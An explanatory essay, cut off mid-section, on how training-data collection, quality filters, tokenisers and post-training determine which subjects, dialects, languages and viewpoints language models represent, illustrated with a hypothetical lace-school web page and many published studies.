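# How training data and tuning choices select the subjects and viewpoints a language model represents

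## How a language model comes to represent a subject

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a passage. Its predictions depend on its weights, numbers (a trillion or more in the largest models) that training adjusts until the program predicts real text well. People usually use such a model through a product. In *Language Models*, a guide for newcomers, Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) distinguish ChatGPT, a product, from the language model underlying it.

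Unless a product adds a search tool, a language model writes about Napoleon or the rules of cricket using only what its training text left in its weights. Its developers decide which text to include, how to cut that text into pieces, how strongly each batch changes the weights, and which answers to reward afterwards. All four decisions affect which subjects the model covers and which viewpoints it expresses. A subject is any topic, person, place, group or work that the model can say something about, and a viewpoint is a position on a question over which reasonable people differ.

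### From a web page to an answer

Few outsiders can watch these decisions. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* that only a handful of organisations know how to select training data, and many of them do not share what they know. One exception is K2-Horizon, a family of six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers, the K2 Team, published the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with a technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), which makes it possible to follow a single page through the whole process. Suppose a retired teacher has put online a 700-word history of a lace school in an imaginary town called Orlenz.

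For a web page to enter the training data, a crawler must first find it. A crawler is a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, held around 250 billion pages by late 2023, according to Albalak and colleagues. The K2 Team combined Common Crawl with two other web collections and with more orderly sources such as Wikipedia, patents and research papers.

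Developers then clean the collected text. The K2 pipeline identifies each page's language, strips out stray lines and personal information, and removes duplicates. If Wikipedia and Common Crawl hold the same text, it keeps the Wikipedia copy. Developers next apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that scores the remaining documents and keeps only those it rates good enough. For K2-Horizon, three classifiers scored 7.75 billion web documents, and each document's best score placed it in one of five tiers. About 950 million documents reached the top tier, and about a billion were in the bottom one. After filtering, developers mix the text by deciding how much of each kind the model will see, and they may repeat some of it. Roughly 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main K2 corpus are synthetic, mostly the output of other language models.

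A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. A program called the tokeniser splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. It might keep "school" whole and break "Orlenz" into two or three pieces. The K2 Team derived its tokeniser's vocabulary from a separate 25-gigabyte sample, which included 9.9 gigabytes of English and 5.9 of Arabic.

The page then changes the weights once or a few times during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The optimiser, the algorithm that uses each batch's error to adjust the weights, makes the actual next token a little more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, or about 34 million tokens per step. A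 page of perhaps 1,000 tokens therefore supplies about one part in 34,000 of the text used in a single update, and later updates can undo its effect.

Post-training is the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The K2 Team also put a "mid-training" phase in between, with 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. For the largest model, the team trained five copies separately, on search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction-following, and used automatic checks to score the results. It then merged the copies and finally trained the merged model to imitate example answers. Many other assistants also learn from people's choices between competing answers. Orlenz is unlikely to come up in any of this training, but post-training can still affect how the model represents it, because it shapes how the model answers, including which example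 it gives when a question leaves the choice open.

### Present, retained, voiced

Suppose the corpus, the whole body of training text, has forty pages that mention the lace school. The school is *present in the data*. If the finished model is given the teacher's page up to the words "the school closed its doors in" and supplies the right year, the school is also *retained in the weights*. If the model is asked a thousand times for a town famous for lace and answers Bruges, Burano or Honiton but never Orlenz, the school is not *voiced by default*. Two pages name the school's founder, but the model supplies someone else's name even when prompted with the teacher's own paragraph, so her name is present in the data but apparently not retained in the weights.

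Researchers measure a subject's presence in training data by counting. This is fairly simple for a language. The K2 Team, for example, had 753 billion tokens of French available for its training mixture, and 17 billion of Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino combined. Mentions of a single person or place are harder to count, because names are ambiguous and writers use pronouns. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) addresses this for English Wikipedia by combining its hyperlinks with two programs, one that matches names to entries and one that identifies what phrases such as "the team" refer to. In an article on the quarterback Josh Allen, "Buffalo" is a football club in one sentence and a city in another, and plain text search cannot distinguish them. As text searches returned more passages, the share that concerned the right subject fell as low as 27%, while with the annotated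 index it stayed above 97%.

Gottesman and colleagues trained twelve small models on this text alone, and the models often failed to learn facts about subjects that appeared in it. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, the models answered 7.4% of questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. The models also learned a fact better when the text named its subject than when it used a pronoun or a description. Larger models retain far more, but outsiders cannot count how often a subject appears in the training data of most of them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that developers often release a model's weights without the exact data mixture, the filters or the list of rejected sources.

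Measuring what a model has retained requires asking it questions rather than relying on counts, and the result depends on how the questions are asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using ten questions per fact and eight tries per question. They graded each question by dividing the number of correct responses by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. They count a fact as encoded if the model's grade exceeds one half on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage up to the missing name. They count it as known only if the grade exceeds one half on all four plain questions, two of which reverse the fact. For example, one question is where Oasis played their first concert, and its reverse is who played their first concert at the Boardwalk club.

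The two standards gave very different results. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to produce 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even after working through intermediate steps. Direct recall failed more often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from little-read pages and 99.5% from popular ones, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from little-read pages, compared with 84.6% of those from popular ones. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) cites a related finding that a model may give a wrong answer while still assigning some probability to the right one. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a subject is missing from the weights. However, developers deliberately include Wikipedia in training data, so these storage rates may not hold for a retired teacher's home page.

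Researchers study a model's default answers by asking open-ended questions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers, whereas 31% of people named it first in an older survey of American students. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers, though the models surely have the word in their vocabulary. Word frequency alone does not explain the models' choices, since only 14 of the 96 categories had a top answer that was also the most commonly used word among the answers given.

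One-word replies to English prompts are limited evidence, but fiction shows a similar pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compared the five names that 19 models most often gave their characters with the five most popular names in civil registers, for English, Spanish, French and German. The lists shared no name except in French, where Leo leads both. It accounts for 16.6% of the named characters and 0.7% of the registered births, although these shares are only roughly comparable because the sources are so different.

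### Subjects, writers and viewpoints

A corpus can mention a group often even if the group wrote little of it. Inspectors, tourists and lace collectors, for example, might have left long accounts of the girls who worked at Orlenz, while the girls themselves left almost nothing. Counting mentions of the girls would not show how little of the text they wrote.

Web text rarely identifies its author. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that an explicit label such as "a blind person" tends to occur in writing about blind people, which may well be by outsiders. A model told to answer as a blind person would then reproduce an outsider's idea of one. They tested this on four models from 2023, with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. For each identity, they compared the models'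 answers with those of people who belonged to the group and people who only imagined belonging to it. When the question was what life is like for the group, models answering as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, and models answering as a non-binary person were significantly closer in 16 of 24. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

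The effect was strongest, at 23 of 24, for White people, so it does not track disadvantage alone. White people seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that names it comes from others. Wang and colleagues also replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, reasoning that names accompany what people write more often than labels do. The answers often moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way, which fits the proposed mechanism. The misportrayal did not appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive. The models tested are now old, but training data still lacks the link between text and its author.

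Viewpoints are separate from both subjects and writers. One historian might praise the lace school for bringing wages to poor families, and another might condemn it for putting eight-year-olds to work. A model could get every name and date right and still always praise the school. Default behaviour measures what a model writes when the prompt specifies no viewpoint, and steerability measures how faithfully it adopts a viewpoint when told to. A model with a lopsided default may be easy to steer, in which case its weights still encode the neglected viewpoint.

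A text is not a reliable guide to its writer's opinions. Novelists write villains, and journalists quote people they disagree with. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality* that a corpus contains the positions that writers and their characters perform, which are not necessarily the writers' own.

### Which stage selects, and whether anyone chose

The main dispute is over which stage most affects what a model represents. One can argue for curation, since the model never trains on pages that the filters discard; for tokenisation, since it splits text in some languages into many more tokens than in others; for the optimiser together with frequency, since a subject that rarely appears causes few updates to the weights; or for human feedback, since it rewards some answers over others whatever the weights contain.

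The same experiment can support more than one of these arguments. Parikh also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Straight after pretraining, 23% of its answers matched the favourite of the 105-model panel. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers, and later stages barely changed it. The increase is some evidence for the influence of post-training, but part of it comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, and the pretrained version already ranked the panel's favourite first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. On this evidence, fine-tuning made the model settle on preferences it had largely learned from the pretraining data.

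Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish who made each layer of a system, what they intended, and what the system then does. This distinction helps show how far anyone chose the outcome in *K2-Horizon*. The team deliberately gave Arabic a large share of the tokeniser's sample because it wanted better coverage of Arabic than general-purpose tokenisers give. It set the balance of the training data less directly. The team trained 33 small models on each of three candidate mixtures, forecast how full-sized models would score on 13 benchmarks, and chose the mixture with the best forecast. That mixture gave 36.8% of its tokens to web text, compared with about 24% in the others. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, but the choice also affected how many lace schools appeared in the training data, even if nobody considered them.

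Some outcomes were unintended. The team carefully varied the software exercises used to train the models but overlooked that the code was always in a folder called "workspace". When the code was somewhere else, the trained model still looked for that folder, and its pass rate fell by 40%.

Literary scholars face a similar puzzle with the canon, the works that schools, critics and publishers treat as most worth preserving and teaching. The canon also results from many separate decisions, most of them made by people who were not trying to draw up a list.

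## The case that dataset curation decides what a model represents

A model can learn about a subject only from the text it is trained on, and developers discard most of the text they collect. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This filtering limits every later stage, because the tokeniser and optimiser process only the remaining text, and human raters can choose only between answers the resulting model can write.

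A filter also applies one rule to every page, so it tends to keep or discard similar pages together. If all forty pages about the Orlenz lace school are short, chatty memoirs by former pupils, a rule that discards one of them will probably discard most of the rest. Curation can therefore remove a rare subject even when nobody objects to it. A subject with thousands of pages in many styles is much less likely to disappear.

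### From upvotes to classifiers

OpenAI used votes on Reddit, a discussion site, to choose the training data for GPT-2, released in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that paying people to filter a full web crawl would have cost too much. They instead collected pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three "karma", the site's tally of users' votes. They took the votes as a sign that other people had found a page "interesting, educational, or just funny". The 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents, a collection called WebText.

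Reddit's users, rather than anyone at OpenAI, picked the subjects in WebText. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys from 2016 in which 71% of those users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, 43% were liberal and 19% were conservative. OpenAI never released WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues examined a public reconstruction. One per cent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* headed the list.

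Google used fixed rules to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, on which it trained its T5 models. The rules dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page that contained a word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without the word list. Of 1.1 billion English pages, 395 million passed the other rules, and 365 million of those also passed the word list. The 30 million pages that the list removed had about 1,400 tokens each, compared with an average of 500, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

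GPT-3's developers replaced the rules with a classifier, a small program that learns from examples to sort documents. Its good examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and its bad examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The classifier gave each new page a score, *s*, between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pages that more closely resembled the good examples. According to the appendix to the GPT-3 paper, the program then drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − *s*.

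The chance of survival depends on how the program draws the numbers. OpenAI used a function called "pareto" from NumPy, a standard mathematics library, with a setting called alpha at 9. NumPy's documentation explains that this function draws from a shifted Pareto distribution whose smallest value is zero. For that distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds some number *x* is (1 + *x*) to the power −alpha. Substituting 1 − *s* for *x* gives (2 − *s*) to the power −9. (The classical Pareto distribution starts at one, so every draw from it would exceed 1 − *s*, and the filter would keep everything.)

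| Score *s* | Chance of keeping the page, alpha = 9 | Chance of keeping the page, alpha = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

A page that scores 0.9 is about 137 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.1. If the forty lace-school pages each scored 0.9, about seventeen of them would reach the model. If each scored 0.1, there would be an 88% chance that none did.

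Brown and colleagues chose an alpha of 9 to keep mostly high-scoring pages and a few unusual ones. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used the same rule with an alpha of 3, which kept 24% of its crawled pages. An alpha of 9 would have kept 6%, and an alpha of 1 would have kept 59%. *The Pile* used 3 because that reduced the crawl to the size needed, so the target size of the dataset affected how likely a page on any subject was to be kept.

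OpenAI also deliberately repeated the sources it rated most highly. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. On average, a sentence in Wikipedia therefore appeared in training nearly eight times as often as a sentence on a web page that passed the filter.

### What the filters removed

Dodge and colleagues examined which pages C4's word list had removed, using a program that estimates which American group's English a page most resembles. The list removed 42% of the pages that the program labelled African American English and 32% of those it aligned with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those it aligned with White speakers. It also removed a disproportionate number of pages discussing LGBTQ+ identities, since it filters out a support group's website as well as pornography if both use a listed word.

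The dialect figures are uncertain because the program that labeled the pages often made mistakes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read some of the pages the program had labeled as being in that dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages the program rated 50–60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated more than 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of what the word list removed was probably spam. But Deas and colleagues also ran a separate program that detects grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running". Applying the word list made all the dialect features they tracked rarer in C4, which supports the original finding.

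They also found that much of the surviving text poorly reflected how people speak. Some of it was song lyrics, and some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect.

C4 also gives some evidence about viewpoints. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a model built on T5, each asking which of two people from different ethnic groups had done something good or bad. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people. To see whether this bias could come from C4, they counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention either group. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles, so changing the mix of news sources would change the attitudes in the data. However, nobody retrained the model on a different mix,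 so the match between corpus and model is only a correlation.

Gururangan and colleagues tested GPT-3's classifier on articles by writers they knew something about. OpenAI had not released the classifier, so they built a copy from the published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Larger schools received higher scores, as did schools in cities and in richer, better-educated areas. Each effect was small. A school's average score was about one point higher where local homes were worth twice as much, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. All the school characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

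The topic of an article mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Under GPT-3's rule, a one-point rise in score increases a page's chance of being kept by 5% to 9%, and a 35-point rise, from 0.3 to 0.65, makes it eight times as likely to be kept. The classifier therefore selected mainly for subject and style, and it affected groups of writers differently partly because they write about different things.

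"Quality" in this sense has little to do with accuracy or literary merit. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of reliable and unreliable news outlets. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the quality score much better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored below amateur fan fiction.

School newspapers are a narrow genre, but a much larger study found the same emphasis on topic. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page where the owners describe themselves, and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations. They then took another page from each site and scored it with ten filters that developers had used. For most filters, they simulated a lenient policy that discards the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and a strict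 one that keeps only the highest-scoring tenth.

With a copy of GPT-3's classifier, the lenient policy discarded 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from estate agents' sites. The strict policy kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites and 37% from game developers' sites. Another classifier, of a type that Meta used for its first LLaMA model, was trained to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia articles cite. Under the lenient policy, it discarded 25% of quilters' pages and 24% of crafters' pages, so it might discard a lace school's pages at a similar rate.

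Nearly all the filters gave individuals' pages higher scores than organisations' pages, even within a topic, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they have editors and budgets. Also contrary to their expectations, a country's wealth did not predict its scores. Location mattered most in the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from northern Europe, partly because it misclassified foreign names as foreign text and partly because many of the East Asian pages did mix languages. A developer who wants an English corpus may think the filter is working as intended, but it also removes English writing about those places.

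### Scoring pages for educational value

Many developers now use one language model to help choose the training text for the next. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024. Its developers used Meta's Llama 3 to rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running so large a model on billions of pages would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to predict its ratings and used that on the rest. The usual threshold for keeping a page is 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) note in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that similar classifiers also helped to select the data for Llama 3 itself and for the European model EuroLLM. Developers still reuse the FineWeb-Edu classifier on other corpora. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) raised the threshold for the second stage of training.

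Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether the classifier scores pages on their educational content or only on an educational style. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages moved from a score of 2 or lower to one that would pass the threshold. The model may have changed some of the content, but scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. The retired teacher's history of the lace school might therefore fail as she wrote it but pass if it were rewritten in the style of an encyclopaedia.

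Some of the error comes from the model that supplied the original ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave students the same instructions, and the students rated 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. The usual disagreement is probably smaller, since these were the pages whose classifier scores changed most when they were rewritten.

Filtering for educational text can sharply reduce a dialect's share of a corpus. The dialect program that Deas and colleagues used labelled about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb, the parent corpus, as African American English, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth of the share. The program makes many mistakes in both corpora, so the ratio is approximate. A request for educational text doesn't mention dialect, but it tends to exclude everyday speech and song lyrics, where the dialect often appears.

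Developers can catch such effects if they read the text they filter out. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers wanted to exclude gambling sites and advertisements and planned to keep pages that scored 3 or more. They lowered the threshold to 2 after finding that most pages with that score were genuine news, stock-market reports, recipes and articles. Apparent signs of gambling were often false alarms, such as the letters "bet" in *Betondan*, a form of the Turkish word for concrete. Other curators of datasets for under-served languages face the same problem and have less text to spare.

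Filtering by the same standard of educational value can also favour different subjects in different languages. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, filtered Romanian web text on FineWeb-Edu's scale, with ratings from a different model. Before filtering, food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English collections. Filtering raised that share in Romanian and lowered it in English. Finance was also over-represented in the filtered Romanian text, while science, mathematics and technology were scarce compared with English. Part of the difference reflects what Romanians publish online, but that cannot explain why the share of food writing moved in opposite directions. The most likely cause is a difference between the two classifiers, or between the kinds of food writing they rated.

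### Removing a subject on purpose

These studies measure how curation changes a dataset. Showing that curation decides what a model knows requires training models that differ only in their data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They wanted to know whether developers could make a freely downloadable model safer by never teaching it about biological weapons. They trained one model on ordinary data and others on data with documents about hazardous biology filtered out, then tested all of them on that subject and on unrelated ones.

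The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed subject, while their general abilities hardly changed. They also needed a great deal of further training on the missing material to catch up. By contrast, when post-training teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions, someone with access to the weights can often reverse this with a little more training. These filtering results are the best evidence for the curation case, because they show that later stages of training do not easily repair the effects of leaving a subject out.

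The result is limited in two ways. First, the filtered models could still use information about the subject when it was in the prompt, so a product with a search tool can fill some of the gaps that curation leaves. Second, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on a subject with a distinctive vocabulary. An ordinary quality filter removes only some of the pages on a subject, and the rest may be enough for the model to learn the main facts. Viewpoints would be even harder to remove, because people on opposite sides of a dispute mostly use the same words, and writers often quote a position to attack it.

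### The developers' defence

Developers reply that a model trained on unfiltered text would be worse at almost everything. Much of Common Crawl is menus, privacy policies, computer code, spam and pornography. Radford and colleagues found many unintelligible documents in it. Gururangan and colleagues, who criticize the filters, agree that some selection is unavoidable.

There is good evidence that filtering helps. Brown and colleagues reported that their reweighting of Common Crawl improved predictions on collections of text that the classifier had not been trained to recognise. Negoiță and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on equal amounts of filtered or unfiltered Romanian text, and the model trained on filtered text did better on all three of their benchmarks.

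The broadest test is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), in which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights each on differently curated data. Filtering for quality improved results on most tasks, even though it left the models with less text. Filtering out toxic language made the models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it, which matters if a developer wants to use them as moderators. Longpre and colleagues concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. They also found that mixing varied sources, such as books and web pages, generally helped, which counts against any filter that makes a corpus more uniform.

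Stricter filtering can make a model worse. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao used a filter like GPT-3's at six levels of strictness and trained a model on each result. Every model received the same 40 gigabytes of text, because the stricter filters drew on more raw pages. The strictest filtering still reduced performance. Since the quantity was equal, the narrower choice of text must have caused the drop.

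Another weakness of the defence is that the benchmarks favour the same kind of text as the filters. Two of the three Romanian benchmarks consist largely of exam questions. A filter that favours educational text should raise scores on those, and it might do so even while removing most of the corpus's text about lace, dialect or home repair, because no benchmark covers those subjects. Deas and colleagues similarly expected African American English to be rare in these corpora because the benchmarks that guide curation come from sources such as academic exams. The developers' evidence shows that filtering makes models more capable on average, but it is weak evidence about subjects that nobody tests, so both sides can be right.

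### Sites that refuse crawlers

Website owners also affect what goes into a corpus. They can use a small file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away, and their terms of service can forbid training on their text. Being left out is not always a loss to the people concerned, because, as Lucy and colleagues point out, some writers would rather not have their work in a model.

More website owners refused AI crawlers once they understood what the crawlers were for. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that feed major training corpora. Between 2023 and 2024, owners used robots.txt to put at least 5% of the text in C4 fully off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was at least 28%. Terms of service limited crawling for a much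 larger share of C4, 45%. Developers can still obtain text that owners have asked crawlers not to take, because crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, archives such as Common Crawl keep older copies of pages, and a developer with enough money can buy a licence.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that about 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler by May 2025, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with only about 9% of sites known for spreading false stories. A developer who respects these blocks will collect a larger share of unreliable news than before. A filter like GPT-3's will not correct this, because Gururangan and colleagues found that it gave reliable and unreliable outlets similar scores.

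How much a model loses when developers exclude sites that block crawlers depends on whether the same information appears elsewhere. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. General knowledge barely suffered, because well-known facts appear on many sites. Performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the excluded sites included major publishers. Rare subjects are even more vulnerable. If only one local newspaper covered the closing of a lace school, and that newspaper blocks crawlers, a developer who respects the block has no other account to use.

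## The case that tokenisation decides, and how it has been tested

Once filtering has selected the pages a model trains on, tokenisation determines how many tokens each one takes up. Developers use tokens to measure the training budget, the length of text a model can handle at once, and the customer's bill. They also fix the tokeniser's vocabulary before training starts. Those who see tokenisation as the decisive stage can therefore argue that some languages, dialects and names are at a disadvantage before the model has learned anything.

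### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, a method borrowed from data compression. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose. Suppose the sample text has only 16 words: "lace" six times, "place" four times, "lane" three times, "nice" twice and "Orlenz" once.

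| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + a | 13 | la |
| 2 | c + e | 12 | ce |
| 3 | la + ce | 10 | lace |
| 4 | p + lace | 4 | place |

If the developers stop here, "lace" and "place" are single tokens, "lane" takes three (la, n, e), and "Orlenz" is still six letters. Each pair of letters in "Orlenz" occurred only once, so all of them were too rare to be merged. Real tokenisers repeat this step many thousands of times on gigabytes of text. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries and GPT-4o's about 200,000.

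Tokenisers split unusual spellings of common words into several tokens, as they do with rare names. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gives the example of "building", which may be one token, while "buildin'" becomes three.

Many tokenisers begin with bytes, the basic units of computer storage, instead of letters. This puts less common scripts at a disadvantage, because the usual encoding gives an unaccented Latin letter one byte and a Hindi or Amharic letter three. An Amharic letter therefore needs two merges to become a single token.

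A rule that runs before the merging can matter more than the sample text. It cuts the text into chunks, usually words, and no token may cross from one chunk into the next. Many such rules define a word as an unbroken run of letters. In the script that Hindi and Nepali share, many vowels are signs attached to consonants. Unicode, the international character standard, classes these signs as marks rather than letters, so a letters-only rule breaks the word at each one. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two tokenisers that differ only in whether the rule accepts marks. The tokeniser that accepts them needed 1.58 tokens per Nepali word, compared with 4.78 for the letters-only one. Under the letters-only rule, raising Nepali's share of the sample from 5% to 95% changed the number of tokens per word by only 1.7%. The same rule is in 63% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on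 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### What doubled fertility costs

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokeniser uses per word. If English has a fertility of 1.25 and another language has 2.5, a document that is 1,000 words long in both takes 1,250 tokens in English and 2,500 in the other language. At $2.50 per million tokens, processing a million such documents costs $3,125 in English and $6,250 in the other language. A model that can handle 128,000 tokens at once has room for about 102,000 words of English but only about 51,000 of the other language.

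The effect on training is easier to overstate. A model relates tokens to one another through attention, and the computing this takes grows with the square of the text's length in tokens. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates that doubling fertility quadruples the cost of training, in what it calls a thought exercise. But developers usually cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many pieces and roughly twice the computing. Attention also accounts for only part of the total computing, as *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) points out.

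In practice, developers often set a budget in tokens and train until it runs out. If a language's fertility doubles, its share of the budget holds half as much text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 billion tokens held about 471 gigabytes of training text with one tokeniser and about 100 gigabytes with another that used a token for every byte. In this case the tokeniser does select, because it affects how much text reaches the model. This matters less for a language with so little text online that developers use all of it.

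### Who pays the premium

Researchers usually measure the disadvantage by counting how many more tokens a language needs than English for professional translations of the same sentences. Petrov and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same content could take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. The same year, Ahia and colleagues showed that speakers of the affected languages pay more for commercial models and often get worse results.

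Developers have since released tokenisers with much larger vocabularies. Two audits show how far these have helped. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) covers 20 African languages, and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) covers 25 combinations of language and script from India.

| Language | GPT-4's tokeniser | GPT-4o's and GPT-5's tokeniser | Lowest premium in the same audit |
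|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.14 (Sarvam-1) |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 1.36 (BLOOM) |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 (Sarvam-30B) |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 2.47 (Gemma 4) |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 5.96 (Qwen 3) |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 (Sarvam-30B) |

The two audits calculate the premium differently. Arimbur and colleagues compare total tokens, while Somide compares tokens per word, which overstates the premium for languages that use fewer, longer words than English. In both, the newer OpenAI tokeniser used far fewer tokens than the older one for Hindi, but no fewer for N'Ko or Santali, which have their own scripts and little text online. The last column, which covers tokenisers that the Indian company Sarvam built for Indian languages, shows that a high premium is avoidable.

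Arimbur and colleagues also worked out the monthly bill for a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats on GPT-4o. It came to about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia.

The disadvantage is smaller for European languages, but it persists. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, found an average of 1.23 tokens per word for English, about 1.5 for French and 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. Ukrainian needed about 17% more than Polish or Czech, which have similarly complex grammar, so grammar alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee fewer tokens either. Llama 3.3's tokeniser split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens, while Qwen3's, which has a larger vocabulary, split it into nine.

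To test how much of the premium comes from the sample text, Serval trained tokenisers on French and English, changing only the French share. With no French in the sample, French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. When a quarter of the sample was French, it needed 1.17 times as many. Adding more French reduced the French token count only a little and noticeably increased the English one. The K2 Team faced a similar trade-off when it gave Arabic a large share of its tokeniser's sample.

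### Does fertility predict what a model knows?

Lundin and colleagues tested whether models do worse in languages with high fertility. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, on five subjects from elementary mathematics to international law. Because OpenAI has not published the tokeniser of its o1 model, they were left with ten models and 50 combinations of model and subject. They fitted a line relating accuracy to fertility for each combination.

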